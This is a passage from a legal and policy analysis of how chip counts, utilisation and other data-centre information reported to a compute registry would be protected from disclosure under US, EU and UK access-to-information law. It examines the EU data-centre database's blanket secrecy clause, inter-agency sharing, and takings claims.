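Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's main law on access to documents, applies to the EU's own institutions. If A files its report with a ministry in Berlin or Dublin, German or Irish law governs requests to that ministry. If the report also ends up in a European Commission database, the regulation governs requests to the Commission. Two copies of the same report could therefore have different protection from disclosure.

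The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend that by another 15. Because the document came from outside, the Commission must consult A unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. It then checks two groups of exceptions in Article 4. The first group, which includes public security, defence and international relations, has no public-interest override. An official who believes that A's alarm layout would help an attacker can refuse to release it on security grounds, and EU courts tend to defer to such judgements. The layout is therefore better protected than it would be under Exemption 4 alone.

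The chip count would come under the second group, which requires refusal where disclosure "would undermine" a firm's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts look for a risk that is reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. They accept a general presumption of secrecy for some kinds of file, such as merger cases, but they have not extended it to everything a company gives a regulator. In *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report because the company had not shown concretely how particular passages would harm it. A would therefore have to explain how disclosure would harm it, for example by letting B use the count to time its own chip orders, and not just assert that the count is commercially sensitive.

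If A explains the harm well, the resident has to show a public interest that outweighs it. A general appeal to transparency rarely succeeds. Evidence that the site is straining the local grid would be stronger, but the resident might then need only the power figure, which the Commission can release without the rest of the report. The case for release is stronger for environmental information, under rules that implement the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to such information.

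If the Commission decides to release the count over A's objection, A can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend release in the meantime. The exceptions that justify a refusal normally last at most 30 years, though the one for commercial interests can last longer if necessary.

A national government that sends a document to the Commission can ask it not to release the document without the government's agreement. The Court of Justice held in *Sweden v. Commission* (2007) that a government refusing to agree must give reasons based on the regulation's own exceptions. A promise of secrecy from A's national authority would therefore not by itself bind the Commission.

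### The British exemptions

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a British official would have 20 working days to respond and three main exemptions to consider. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests. It is a qualified exemption, so even if A proves the prejudice, the official must release the chip count unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs that in releasing it. A is fairly likely to win if the count is current, but less likely if it is four years old.

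Section 41 covers information that the government obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. The information must be genuinely private, and A must have supplied it in circumstances that imposed a duty of confidence. For commercial information, A would generally also have to show that disclosure would harm it. The exemption is called absolute because the act's own public-interest test does not apply, but the public interest still matters because it is a defence to a claim for breach of confidence. The resident therefore needs a good reason to override the confidence, whereas under section 43 the government needs a good reason to keep the secret. A "confidential" stamp on A's form would help show that section 41 applies but would not decide the matter.

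Section 44 applies when another law prohibits disclosure, and works much like Exemption 3. For example, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 forbids disclosure of information obtained under the act about a particular business for as long as the business operates, with listed exceptions that include consent and the purposes of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A compute law could include a similar prohibition, but it would not be a ground for refusing requests for environmental information, which fall under separate regulations. Those regulations apply if the resident asks only about emissions from A's diesel generators.

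The official could also withhold details of security arrangements under the exemptions for national security, crime prevention or health and safety. However, A has weak procedural rights. Official guidance encourages public bodies to consult firms before releasing their information, but the act gives A no right to appeal a decision to release it. A would have to go to court, for instance to seek an injunction, while the resident can complain to the Information Commissioner for free.

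The table gives the likely results for A's January 2027 report if no secrecy law covers the registry. These results are judgements, since none of the courts has ruled on a compute registry.

| Field | US, Exemption 4 only | EU, report held by the Commission | UK, no statutory prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model and count | Probably withheld, though a requester could compare the count to Allied's headcount | Withheld if A explains the harm and no public interest overrides it | Probably withheld while the figures are current |
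| Utilisation, customers, planned orders | Withheld if A keeps them private and harm is foreseeable | Withheld on the same condition, with a stronger case for A | Withheld, probably under both section 41 and section 43 |
| Serial numbers | Doubtful | Withheld if officials accept a security risk | Probably withheld on security or crime grounds |
| Security arrangements | Not covered, so the agency needs another exemption | Withheld, with no public-interest override | Withheld, probably on security or crime grounds |

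### What the AI laws and bills protect

No AI law in this comparison sets up a compute registry. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their secrecy clauses are still relevant because drafters of a registry law will probably borrow from them.

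Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), developers send the state's emergency services office reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these documents and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government after officials have considered the risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not require chip inventories, and it does not mention foreign governments as recipients.

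New York's RAISE Act likewise requires information about models and incidents instead of hardware, and it lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Once information reaches a state office, New York's general records law protects trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a firm's competitive position. An operator in New York would thus face roughly the harm test that the Supreme Court removed from federal records law in 2019.

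The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much of its structure from California but protects different documents. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would assess the largest AI developers. Section 5(r) exempts these assessments, with their summaries and supporting materials, from disclosure under "section 552 of title 5", but does not cite section 552(b)(3). Congress's intention is clear, but after the gun-tracing cases a requester in the Ninth Circuit, which covers Silicon Valley, could argue that the missing citation makes the exemption ineffective.

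Section 5(r) also covers only material that reaches the Commerce Department under section 5. The department receives incident reports and quarterly risk summaries under section 4, which requires it to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. That requirement does not exempt the reports and summaries from FOIA. Developers may redact the documents they publish under section 4, but they must send the department an unredacted copy. Only FOIA's ordinary exemptions would then protect the redacted passages. Exemption 4 would cover much of this material, since courts have treated records of a product's safety as commercial. It might not cover a passage that a developer removed for public safety reasons.

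Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies of incident reports and assessments. An exemption from federal FOIA would not protect those copies, because FOIA binds only federal agencies and each state's own records law covers what its offices hold. A journalist whose federal request was denied could file another in whichever participating state has the most open records law.

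Sections 4 and 5 of the July text do not require chip counts or data-centre locations, and they create no power to send reports abroad. The closest thing to a registry is a disclosure statement that lists a developer's offices and main owners, and the department would publish the names of developers that file one. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

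Two newer proposals could bring the government closer to collecting compute data. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let a Commerce Department body require companies to respect limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the obvious input, and the government could hardly enforce a limit on it without measuring it, so this authority might lead to something like a registry. The comparison mentions neither a chip registry nor data transfers to foreign governments in any of the three bills, but it is short and could easily have left out such details.

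### The price of certainty

A firm gets the most certainty from a secrecy clause that cites Exemption 3, leaves officials no choice and names the protected fields. The clause also has to follow the data into other offices. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has wording for this, since it exempted the threat reports it covers from state and local disclosure laws as well as from FOIA. Adapted to a compute registry, the core of a clause might read:

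> The Secretary shall withhold from the public, under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code, the chip models, chip counts, serial numbers, utilisation, customers, planned chip orders and security arrangements that an operator reports under this Act. No State or local law shall require the disclosure of this information.

The federal contractors already had a clause like this, but it bound only one of the two agencies that received their workforce reports. Covering both would have spared them years of litigation. Civil rights law makes it a crime for staff of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to publish the reports before legal proceedings begin. Courts have held that this prohibition does not extend to the Labor Department, so the same form was secret at the commission but open to requests at the department. An operator is better protected by a clause that attaches secrecy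 to the information and binds every official recipient.

The public would see the gap in the prohibition as a benefit, because journalists could not have pursued those 16,755 reports without it. If the prohibition had covered both agencies, no court would have considered whether publication would harm the contractors.

This drawback is greater in the United States than in Europe, because neither Exemption 3 nor Exemption 4 contains a public-interest override. If A's site held twice as many chips as A had told the county, an EU official could weigh that fact when deciding whether to release the records, but an American official applying the clause above could not. Congress could still use its own powers to demand the records, since FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress, but the resident would have to persuade a committee to do so.

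Some of that loss is avoidable. The clause does not cover owners, addresses or rounded power capacity, so the resident could still learn who runs the site and roughly how large it is. Congress could also add an end date for each field, after which the ordinary exemptions would apply again. A would know when it filed that its chip count was protected until, say, July 2028. Losing the clause's protection then would do A little harm, because the 2027 count would be of little use to B. Only an override would help a resident who needs the number in 2027, but any override strong enough to be useful would also take away some of the certainty that the firm wanted from the clause.

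## Choosing between blanket and case-by-case secrecy: the EU data-centre database

A secrecy clause that lists the fields it protects leaves the rest of a report open to the public. Since 2024, EU rules have instead made confidential all information about individual sites in the EU's data-centre database, the closest existing thing to a compute registry. Journalists, environmental lawyers and some members of the European Parliament now argue that such broad secrecy is unlawful.

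### What operators report

The database exists because of the Energy Efficiency Directive, an EU law from 2023. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), using powers the directive gives it. The regulation covers every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment. On Epoch AI's power figures, that is about 340 H100s, so even operator C would have to report if the invented country were in the EU. Operators report once a year on the previous calendar year.

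Each report starts with the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date. It also gives the redundancy of the power and cooling systems, meaning how much spare equipment would take over after a failure. It then lists 24 indicators. Most are environmental, such as total energy use, energy from backup generators, water use, waste heat, refrigerants and renewable energy. Others describe the computing, including installed power, server and storage capacity, network bandwidth and data traffic.

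The form doesn't ask for chip models, chip counts or customers, but the energy figures reveal more than environmental impact. Suppose operator A's largest site has 86 megawatts (MW) of installed computing equipment, which used 527,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the 8,760 hours of a year:

527,000 MWh ÷ (86 MW × 8,760 h) ≈ 70%

The equipment drew 70% of its rated power on average. This only roughly indicates how busy it was, because idle chips draw some power and busy ones often draw less than their rating. Still, a competitor could estimate A's utilisation from two figures that A reported for an energy policy.

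The European Commission can see every report, while a national government sees only those from its own territory. The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU on an online dashboard. A country's average for one type or size of data centre appears only if the category contains at least three centres. No minimum applies to a country's total power, energy and water use, so if only one centre in a country reported, the national totals would be that centre's own figures.

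### How the clause got into the regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a draft released for consultation in December 2023, had no secrecy clause. Its Article 5 provided for publishing the data in aggregate and gave officials access to the individual reports. It did not cover how officials should handle requests for those reports, so the ordinary access laws would have applied.

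Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, submitted comments at the start of 2024. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that both proposed an identical new article classifying all information on individual data centres as confidential, so that it could not be obtained even through a freedom-of-information request. The Commission's final text of March 2024 included the proposal almost word for word as Article 5(5).

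The clause requires the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". This includes the site's name and municipality, even where a public permit already gives both. The clause also classifies this information as commercially confidential under the EU's general access regulation and under Directive 2003/4, which governs requests to national authorities for environmental information.

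AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reports that Commission spokeswoman Anna-Kaisa Itkonen rejected "the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying". The Commission also told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and an unnamed EU official said that the final text reflected the feedback received.

The December draft gives this defence some support, since it already limited the Commission's own publications to aggregates. But a limit on what the Commission publishes unprompted is much weaker than a ban on answering requests, and the ban appeared only after the consultation. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by English barristers, adds that Microsoft and DigitalEurope also asked for changes that the Commission did not adopt. The barristers found no detailed official explanation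 of why it adopted the ban.

### The operators' case

Landmark Chambers quotes Microsoft's reasons for the clause at length. Microsoft expected competitors and campaign groups to request the raw data, and argued that figures for electricity use and data traffic would show competitors which local markets were growing fastest and where to invest. The utilisation estimate above suggests that this commercial concern is reasonable, at least for recent figures, even if a lobbyist wrote the clause.

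Microsoft also raised security concerns. An attacker who knows a site's total bandwidth knows roughly how much traffic it would take to overwhelm it. Traffic data more detailed than monthly figures could show attackers whether a trial attack had worked, and high electricity use could point them to strategically important sites, some of which hold government data at undisclosed locations. The bandwidth argument is strong, but the one about detailed traffic data has little force here because the database holds only yearly figures. Information about redundancy may deserve more protection than anything Microsoft listed in that passage, since a saboteur could use it to work out whether destroying one transformer would stop the site.

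According to sources close to the matter cited by Schmidt and Joyner, another reason for the secrecy is that the Commission fears operators would stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if each site's figures became public.

Blanket secrecy also saves work and avoids inconsistent decisions. The database covers about 770 sites with 24 indicators each, or roughly 18,500 figures. Under case-by-case secrecy, if someone asked for all of them, officials in up to 27 countries would have to consider the figures one by one, and they might reach different answers about the same company.

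### The Aarhus objection

The Aarhus Convention, to which the EU is a party, allows only limited exceptions to the public's right to environmental information. A government may withhold commercial information that the law keeps confidential to protect a legitimate economic interest, but it must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Under the EU's own rules, the public interest in releasing information on emissions overrides commercial interests, as Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains.

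Article 5(5) appears to settle the weighing of interests in advance, which is a problem because the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-266/09 (2010) that officials must balance the interests in each individual case. Lawmakers may give officials criteria to make this easier, but can't excuse them from examining the request. The committee that reviews compliance with the Convention took a similar view of Slovakia, whose nuclear authority had drawn up a list of sensitive information that officials could never release. The committee found that declaring whole categories of environmental information unconditionally confidential was incompatible with the Convention. An energy department will struggle to defend blanket secrecy for a database of data centres if even a nuclear regulator can't impose it.

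The Commission could argue that Article 5(5) establishes only that the data affect commercial interests, and that officials must still decide whether a public interest outweighs them, as both access laws require. This reading would probably make the second part of the clause defensible. But it is hard to reconcile with the first part, an unqualified order to keep everything confidential, and the Commission has not encouraged governments to read the clause that way. In early 2025, a senior official reminded national authorities by email that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all the individual data, according to Schmidt and Joyner.

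Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the Aarhus committee, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected to the clause's breadth rather than to secrecy itself, and said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to delete the clause, calling it "unlawful" in a covering email.

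The emissions rule would open only part of the database to disclosure. Energy from backup generators is closely tied to exhaust fumes, and waste heat leaves the site, so there is a good case for counting both as information on emissions. Total electricity and water use are also environmental information, but they measure what a site takes in, so officials would probably have to weigh the operator's interests before releasing them. Bandwidth has only a weak connection to the environment.

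The clause also appears inconsistent with the directive that authorises it. Article 12 of the directive requires governments to make data centres publish information on their energy performance, except for what trade-secret or confidentiality law protects. The Commission repeated this duty in the regulation's preamble and wrote that operators should make their indicators public. Yet it concluded that all the reported data had to stay confidential, based on the exception for trade secrets and the rule that the database publishes only aggregates. An exception for some of the information does not justify secrecy for all of it, and a delegated regulation can't override its parent directive.

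The two texts may be compatible because Article 5(5) applies to the Commission and governments. An operator could still have to publish its own figures while officials refuse to release their copy. A resident would then have a legal right to the information but would depend on the operator to publish it and on a government willing to enforce that duty.

### Requests in 27 countries and a complaint

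Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes how reporters filed freedom-of-information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, and separately asked the Commission for a sample of its dataset. The reporters say they met a "wall of silence" and accuse the Commission of stonewalling journalists. Given the clause and the 2025 email, refusals were likely, whatever an individual official might have thought of the public interest.

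In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports took the dispute to the Aarhus committee. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission has breached all three of the Convention's main rights: access to information, public participation in decisions and access to justice. It objects both to the rule and to how the Commission applies it. It says people can't participate usefully in a decision on a data centre without knowing how much water and power data centres use.

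The Slovak finding gives the complaint a good chance of succeeding on access to information. A win would not release the data by itself, though, because the committee can't annul an EU regulation. According to Transparency International EU, the committee has already found the EU non-compliant five times on participation and access to justice, and two of those cases are still open. A judgment from the EU's courts would have a more direct effect.

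### Labels that show ratios

The Commission has designed a partial exception. Under its new rating scheme, the database would automatically issue a public label for each data centre that reports, like the energy label on a fridge. The March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), rewrites Article 5(5) so that information on the label, "in the form in which it appears on the label", no longer counts as commercially confidential, while everything else an operator reports remains protected.

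The label grades two ratios from A to G. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment, and water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour the equipment consumes. Under the revised draft from July, as summarised by the law firm Linklaters in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a PUE of at most 1.15 earns an A and a PUE above 1.90 earns a G. The corresponding limits for WUE are 0.10 and 1.00. The label also covers the site's energy sources, its flexibility towards the grid and its readiness to supply waste heat.

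Lighthouse Reports complains that these ratios replace the real totals. If A's largest site uses 527 million kilowatt-hours for computing and just qualifies for an A on water, it takes in about 53 million litres a year. An equally busy 500 kW centre with a poor WUE of 1.5 gets a G but uses less than 5 million litres. The larger site would get the better grade despite drawing more than ten times as much water from the local supply. The grades are useful to a customer comparing efficiency, but much less useful to a neighbour worried about a drought.

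Industry has objections too. The trade association CCIA published *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) on the day the Commission adopted the scheme.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) appeared on 21 September 2026. A delegated regulation does not enter into force when the Commission adopts it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, first have two months to object, as The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported. On 7 October an official EU page, ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), still described the scheme as proposed. Campaigners asked members of Parliament's industry committee to object because of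 Article 5(5), and WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) gave 9 November as the deadline.

The scheme was very probably not in force on 5 December 2026. The two-month objection period, which began at adoption, ended on Saturday 21 November. If the Commission published the regulation in the EU's Official Journal the following Monday, the 20-day wait in the drafts would bring it into force on 13 December. It could have taken effect sooner only if both institutions had cleared it early, and either can normally ask for two more months. Whether either objected is unconfirmed. Until the regulation takes effect, the 2024 clause applies unchanged. In any case, the drafts set 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels.

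### What the reporting figures can show

The clause was supposed to make operators willing to report, but the record so far is poor. About 770 data centres had reported by April 2026, or 36% of those that should have, according to EU data that Schmidt and Joyner cite. That implies that nearly 1,400 of about 2,100 eligible sites had not reported. The Commission considered only 80% of the submitted data accurate and reliable. The Netherlands has 104 listed data centres, compared with 186 commercial ones.

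The promise of secrecy was in the regulation before the first reporting deadline, in September 2024, but it was not enough to get most operators to report. These figures don't establish whether the promise helped, because nobody knows what share would have reported without it. That share might have been lower, as the Commission feared, or the same 36%. The scheme was also new, and some operators may not have known about it or may have expected no penalty.

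The Dutch gap is even harder to interpret. A commercial centre below 500 kW has no duty to report, while a bank's own data centre may have to report without being commercial, so the difference of 82 doesn't measure how many firms broke the law. The 80% figure also doesn't show whether operators made honest mistakes or deliberately skewed their numbers. But secrecy makes both harder to catch, because a local water company or a university researcher can't compare a site's report with what they know about the site.

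The labels may provide better evidence. If reporting falls once each site has a public grade, the Commission's fear will look more justified. If reporting rises, perhaps because customers start asking for labels, the case for secrecy will be weaker. But the March draft also simplifies the form and adds automatic error checks, and both could increase reporting, so the comparison will be imperfect.

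### Drafting for two kinds of data

The EU put environmental, commercial and security data into one database and then wrote one rule for all of it. The fields need different rules:

| Data in the EU database | Main concern about release | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Backup generator energy, waste heat | Little harm to the operator | Publish for each site |
| Total yearly energy and water use | Competitors could estimate how busy the site was | Publish for each site, after the year has ended |
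| Installed computing power, computing energy, server capacity, data traffic | Competitors could estimate capacity and demand more closely | Presume confidential, but weigh each request |
| Bandwidth, redundancy | Attackers could plan around them | Withhold on security grounds |

Publishing the figures in the second row sacrifices some confidentiality, because anyone who has a site's total energy use and its rounded power capacity can estimate its average utilisation. But a yearly average published months later does not reveal when a training run began, and residents have no other reliable way to learn how much the site takes from the grid and the water supply.

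For a European compute registry, the core of a clause might read:

> The authority shall publish each site's yearly energy use, water use and emissions. It shall withhold serial numbers and security arrangements on grounds of public security. It shall presume that releasing chip models, chip counts, utilisation, customers or planned chip orders would harm the operator, and shall release them only if the public interest in disclosure outweighs that harm.

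The presumption spares officials most of the paperwork. They can treat A's chip count as commercially sensitive without asking A to prove it, and consider only whether the requester's reason is strong enough to override that. This fits the Court's ruling in C-266/09, which allows general criteria as long as someone still examines each request. Operators lose some certainty that their data will stay secret, though probably not much for chip counts, because these add little to the environmental debate once energy and water figures are public.

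The list of fields that officials always withhold must stay short and exclude environmental data. The Slovak list failed even though it concerned nuclear sites, so calling a water figure "security information" would not protect it from disclosure. Collecting environmental data and the withheld fields on separate forms, under separate laws, would be safer still, because a journalist's request for water records would not lead officials to a file containing serial numbers.

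Defence sites need their own rule. The March draft exempts a data centre from all reporting if it exclusively supports defence and civil protection. Microsoft had complained that nobody knew who decides which sites qualify, and the draft article still does not name a decision-maker. A wrongly exempt site would make an energy database's totals slightly too low, but in a compute registry it could be the site that the treaty exists to find. The national authority should therefore decide on exemptions and keep a record of each one.

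Operators have their own reason to prefer the narrower, split clause. If a court refuses to apply Article 5(5), bandwidth and redundancy data will lose their special protection along with the water figures, and each operator will have to rely on the ordinary exceptions. Under the split clause, a court could order the release of a water figure without affecting the rule that protects the serial numbers.

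## Limiting what the government itself may do with the data

Public-records exemptions cover only what officials release to people who request records. They do not limit how the national authority uses the reports it holds or which other offices see them, so a tax inspector could still see serial numbers that are withheld from a journalist. To limit use and sharing within government, the law needs a purpose limit, a rule that officials may use data only for the purpose for which they collected it.

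Many government offices could use operator A's January 2027 report. The tax office could compare A's chips with the depreciation A claims on them, and antitrust lawyers could calculate that A has 65% of the invented country's AI chips. A procurement officer negotiating a cloud contract could use A's utilisation figure to bargain. If the pages on security arrangements name guards and maintenance contractors, immigration officers could look them up. A treaty declaration requires none of these uses, and A had no choice about filing the report.

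Individual officials could also profit from the data. Someone at the national authority could leak A's next chip order to B, or buy shares in the supplier before A announces the order. Buying shares discloses nothing, so a law that punishes only disclosure doesn't cover it. Insider-trading law does, and the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that federal employees may not use non-public information from their jobs for private profit. Tips to outsiders can be harder to prosecute. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit threw out fraud convictions over leaks of a health agency's planned payment rates to a hedge fund, holding that the agency's regulatory plans were not property. A prosecutor would probably have a stronger case over a leaked chip order, because the order is A's commercial secret.

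### Three American secrecy laws

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 USC 1905, is the general rule on disclosure for federal employees. It makes it a crime to disclose protected information "to any extent not authorized by law" (wording from an older version of the act, copied in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*). The act covers information about a firm's operations and equipment, so it would probably cover A's chip count. But it restricts only disclosure, not use, so the officials who run the registry could use A's report against A in another matter without breaking it. Another statute, or a regulation based on one, can also authorise disclosure, and an agency that wants to share data can often find one.

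An official convicted under the act faces up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Justice Department guide for prosecutors, the government must prove that a federal employee disclosed confidential information, so a firm that only suspects a leak can offer little evidence. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a research centre that compiles prosecution records, lists two prosecutions in fiscal 2026. The low number may mean that leaks of business data are rare, but such leaks are also hard to trace.

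Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which the 2024 proposed rule relies on for secrecy, protects the confidentiality of firms' data more directly, though the President can lift that protection on national-defence grounds. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, a firm need only request confidential treatment to be covered. A wilful violation carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

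It's unclear whether section 705(d) stops one agency from passing a report to another. Until 1992, according to govinfo's amendment notes, the section also had a paragraph on old price-control records that barred disclosure "to another Federal agency" other than the Justice Department. Congress evidently knew how to forbid sharing between agencies, but the surviving text has no such words. Congress probably deleted the paragraph only because it was outdated, since the records dated from before May 1953. Even so, an operator would be unwise to assume that "disclosed" includes a transfer to the tax office.

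The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) is much stricter. When an agency collects information for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality, the act requires it to use that information "exclusively" for statistical purposes, according to the text on govinfo. The act's definitions rule out release under FOIA and any administrative, regulatory or law-enforcement use that affects a particular respondent. Outsiders can work with the data only as "agents", who include researchers who sign an agreement to do exclusively statistical work, according to OMB.report's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA)*. FindLaw's *44 U.S.C. § 3572* gives the penalty for wilful disclosure as up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

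| Law | Use within the agency | Passing data to another agency | Maximum prison term | Could it support a treaty declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | No limit | Allowed if another law authorises it | 1 year | Yes, once another law authorises the transfer |
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | No limit in the secrecy clause | Unclear, with no express ban | 1 year | Yes, through a presidential finding on national defence |
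| CIPSEA | Statistics only | Statistical work only, under strict conditions | 5 years | No |

The presidential finding is an awkward basis for a treaty. The President would have to find that withholding A's chip count from a receiving body harms national defence, and a successor could find the opposite. The section also sets no conditions on how the recipient uses the count. The finding would be adequate for an urgent first declaration, but not for declarations every 90 days.

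CIPSEA fails for a more basic reason. It bars regulatory uses of the data that affect a particular respondent. Suppose A reports 60,000 chips at its largest site and the national authority suspects that the building holds 80,000. The authority couldn't send an inspector because of what A wrote on the form, or fine A for a false figure. It also couldn't pass the site's figures to the receiving body for its inspectors to use. CIPSEA allows other uses with the firm's informed consent, but an operator hiding 20,000 chips is unlikely to give it.

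Even the national total of 185,000 might reveal too much. Operator B could subtract its own 60,000 and learn that Operator A has at most 125,000 chips, only 4% above the true number. Statistical agencies normally suppress totals that let one respondent estimate another's figure so closely.

### The energy agency's survey

The US government plans to collect data-centre reports under CIPSEA. On 27 November 2026, its energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. That threshold is twice the EU's, but even operator C would exceed it. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents, aims to start in 2027 and would publish the results only in aggregate, as CIPSEA requires. The public can comment until 26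 January 2027.

The notice leaves open whether firms must answer, but in April EIA (2026) wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned a mandatory national survey after voluntary pilots. The pilot questions covered electricity consumption, on-site generation, cooling and "server metrics", so the final survey may well overlap with a compute registry.

EIA pledged to firms in nine surveys in 2018 that it would use their answers "for statistical purposes only" and would not disclose them in identifiable form without consent. On forms outside CIPSEA, EIA instead warns companies in its standard notice that it must give company-level data to other federal agencies that request them for official use, which may include law enforcement. The protection therefore depends on which law EIA invokes for a particular form, and a firm has to read the notice to find out.

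The national authority running a compute registry could not use A's survey answers, but it could check the registry against the survey's published totals. If data centres in a state used far more electricity than the registered sites could account for, some AI sites might be missing from the registry. The comparison would be rough, because the survey also covers ordinary data centres, and EIA could not tell the authority where to look.

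CIPSEA also protects only the answers that EIA collects under its pledge. Other offices can get similar facts elsewhere. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, federal energy regulators have approved a requirement that utilities in the PJM grid in the eastern United States report customers that use 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. If A's sites were in that region, its two larger ones would be on the register. Congress also passed a bill on 1 December that requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, a survey of utilities. EIA generally publishes the survey's results company by company.

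### When a broken promise becomes a taking

Suppose the law in 2027 guarantees that company A's chip count will stay inside the US government, and Congress removes that guarantee in 2029. Company A might be able to claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

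The chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data on its pesticides so that it could sell the products. Under a 1978 law, the EPA could use one company's data to assess a competitor's product and could publish much of the health and safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as such. Whether the government had taken that property depended largely on the protection the pesticide law gave the data when Monsanto submitted it.

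Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise secrecy. Monsanto cited the Trade Secrets Act, but the Court did not regard that Act's criminal ban on unauthorised disclosure as a guarantee to firms. From October 1972 until the 1978 changes took effect, the pesticide law let companies mark their trade secrets and restricted what the EPA could do with them. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that protection, so the EPA would be taking its property if the agency broke the promise and Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation. Monsanto could not expect the same protection for data it filed later, because it knew the new rules when it filed. Even for data filed in the protected years, Monsanto could not stop the disclosure and could only claim money afterwards.

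On this reasoning, the Trade Secrets Act alone would give A no claim. Section 705(d) makes an express promise but also lets the President lift it, so a disclosure under that power would be hard to call a breach. The drafters of a registry law should write the treaty transfer into the law before the first report arrives. If Congress adds it in 2029, the reports already on file could lead to claims. The sums might be small, since a two-year-old chip count is worth little to competitors.

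Advance notice may protect the government less than it did in 1984. Monsanto filed its data to get permission to sell pesticides, and the Court treated that permission as a valuable benefit in exchange. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit. A data-centre operator that reports only because the law requires it to could argue that it received nothing in exchange for its secrets. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, accepted a similar argument in 2002, when it struck down a Massachusetts law that would have required tobacco companies to submit ingredient lists that the state could publish.

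*Monsanto* gives a firm little protection against the tax office using its registry data. An audit that uses the firm's chip count doesn't reveal the count to competitors, so the secret keeps its value, and the Constitution's protection of property probably won't stop the audit. A firm that objects needs a rule limiting the purposes for which the government may use the data.

### The census in wartime

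In 1940, the law allowed the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the bureau gave the army tables that showed how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each area of the West Coast, in some cities down to the block. The tables contained no names, so the bureau could maintain that it had kept to that limit. The army used the tables to plan the removal of more than 100,000 people to camps.

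In March 1942, Congress removed the promise of census confidentiality by passing the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give other agencies any census information for use in the war, despite any earlier law. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reported in 2007 that the Census Bureau used this power in August 1943 to give the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The power lapsed in 1947.

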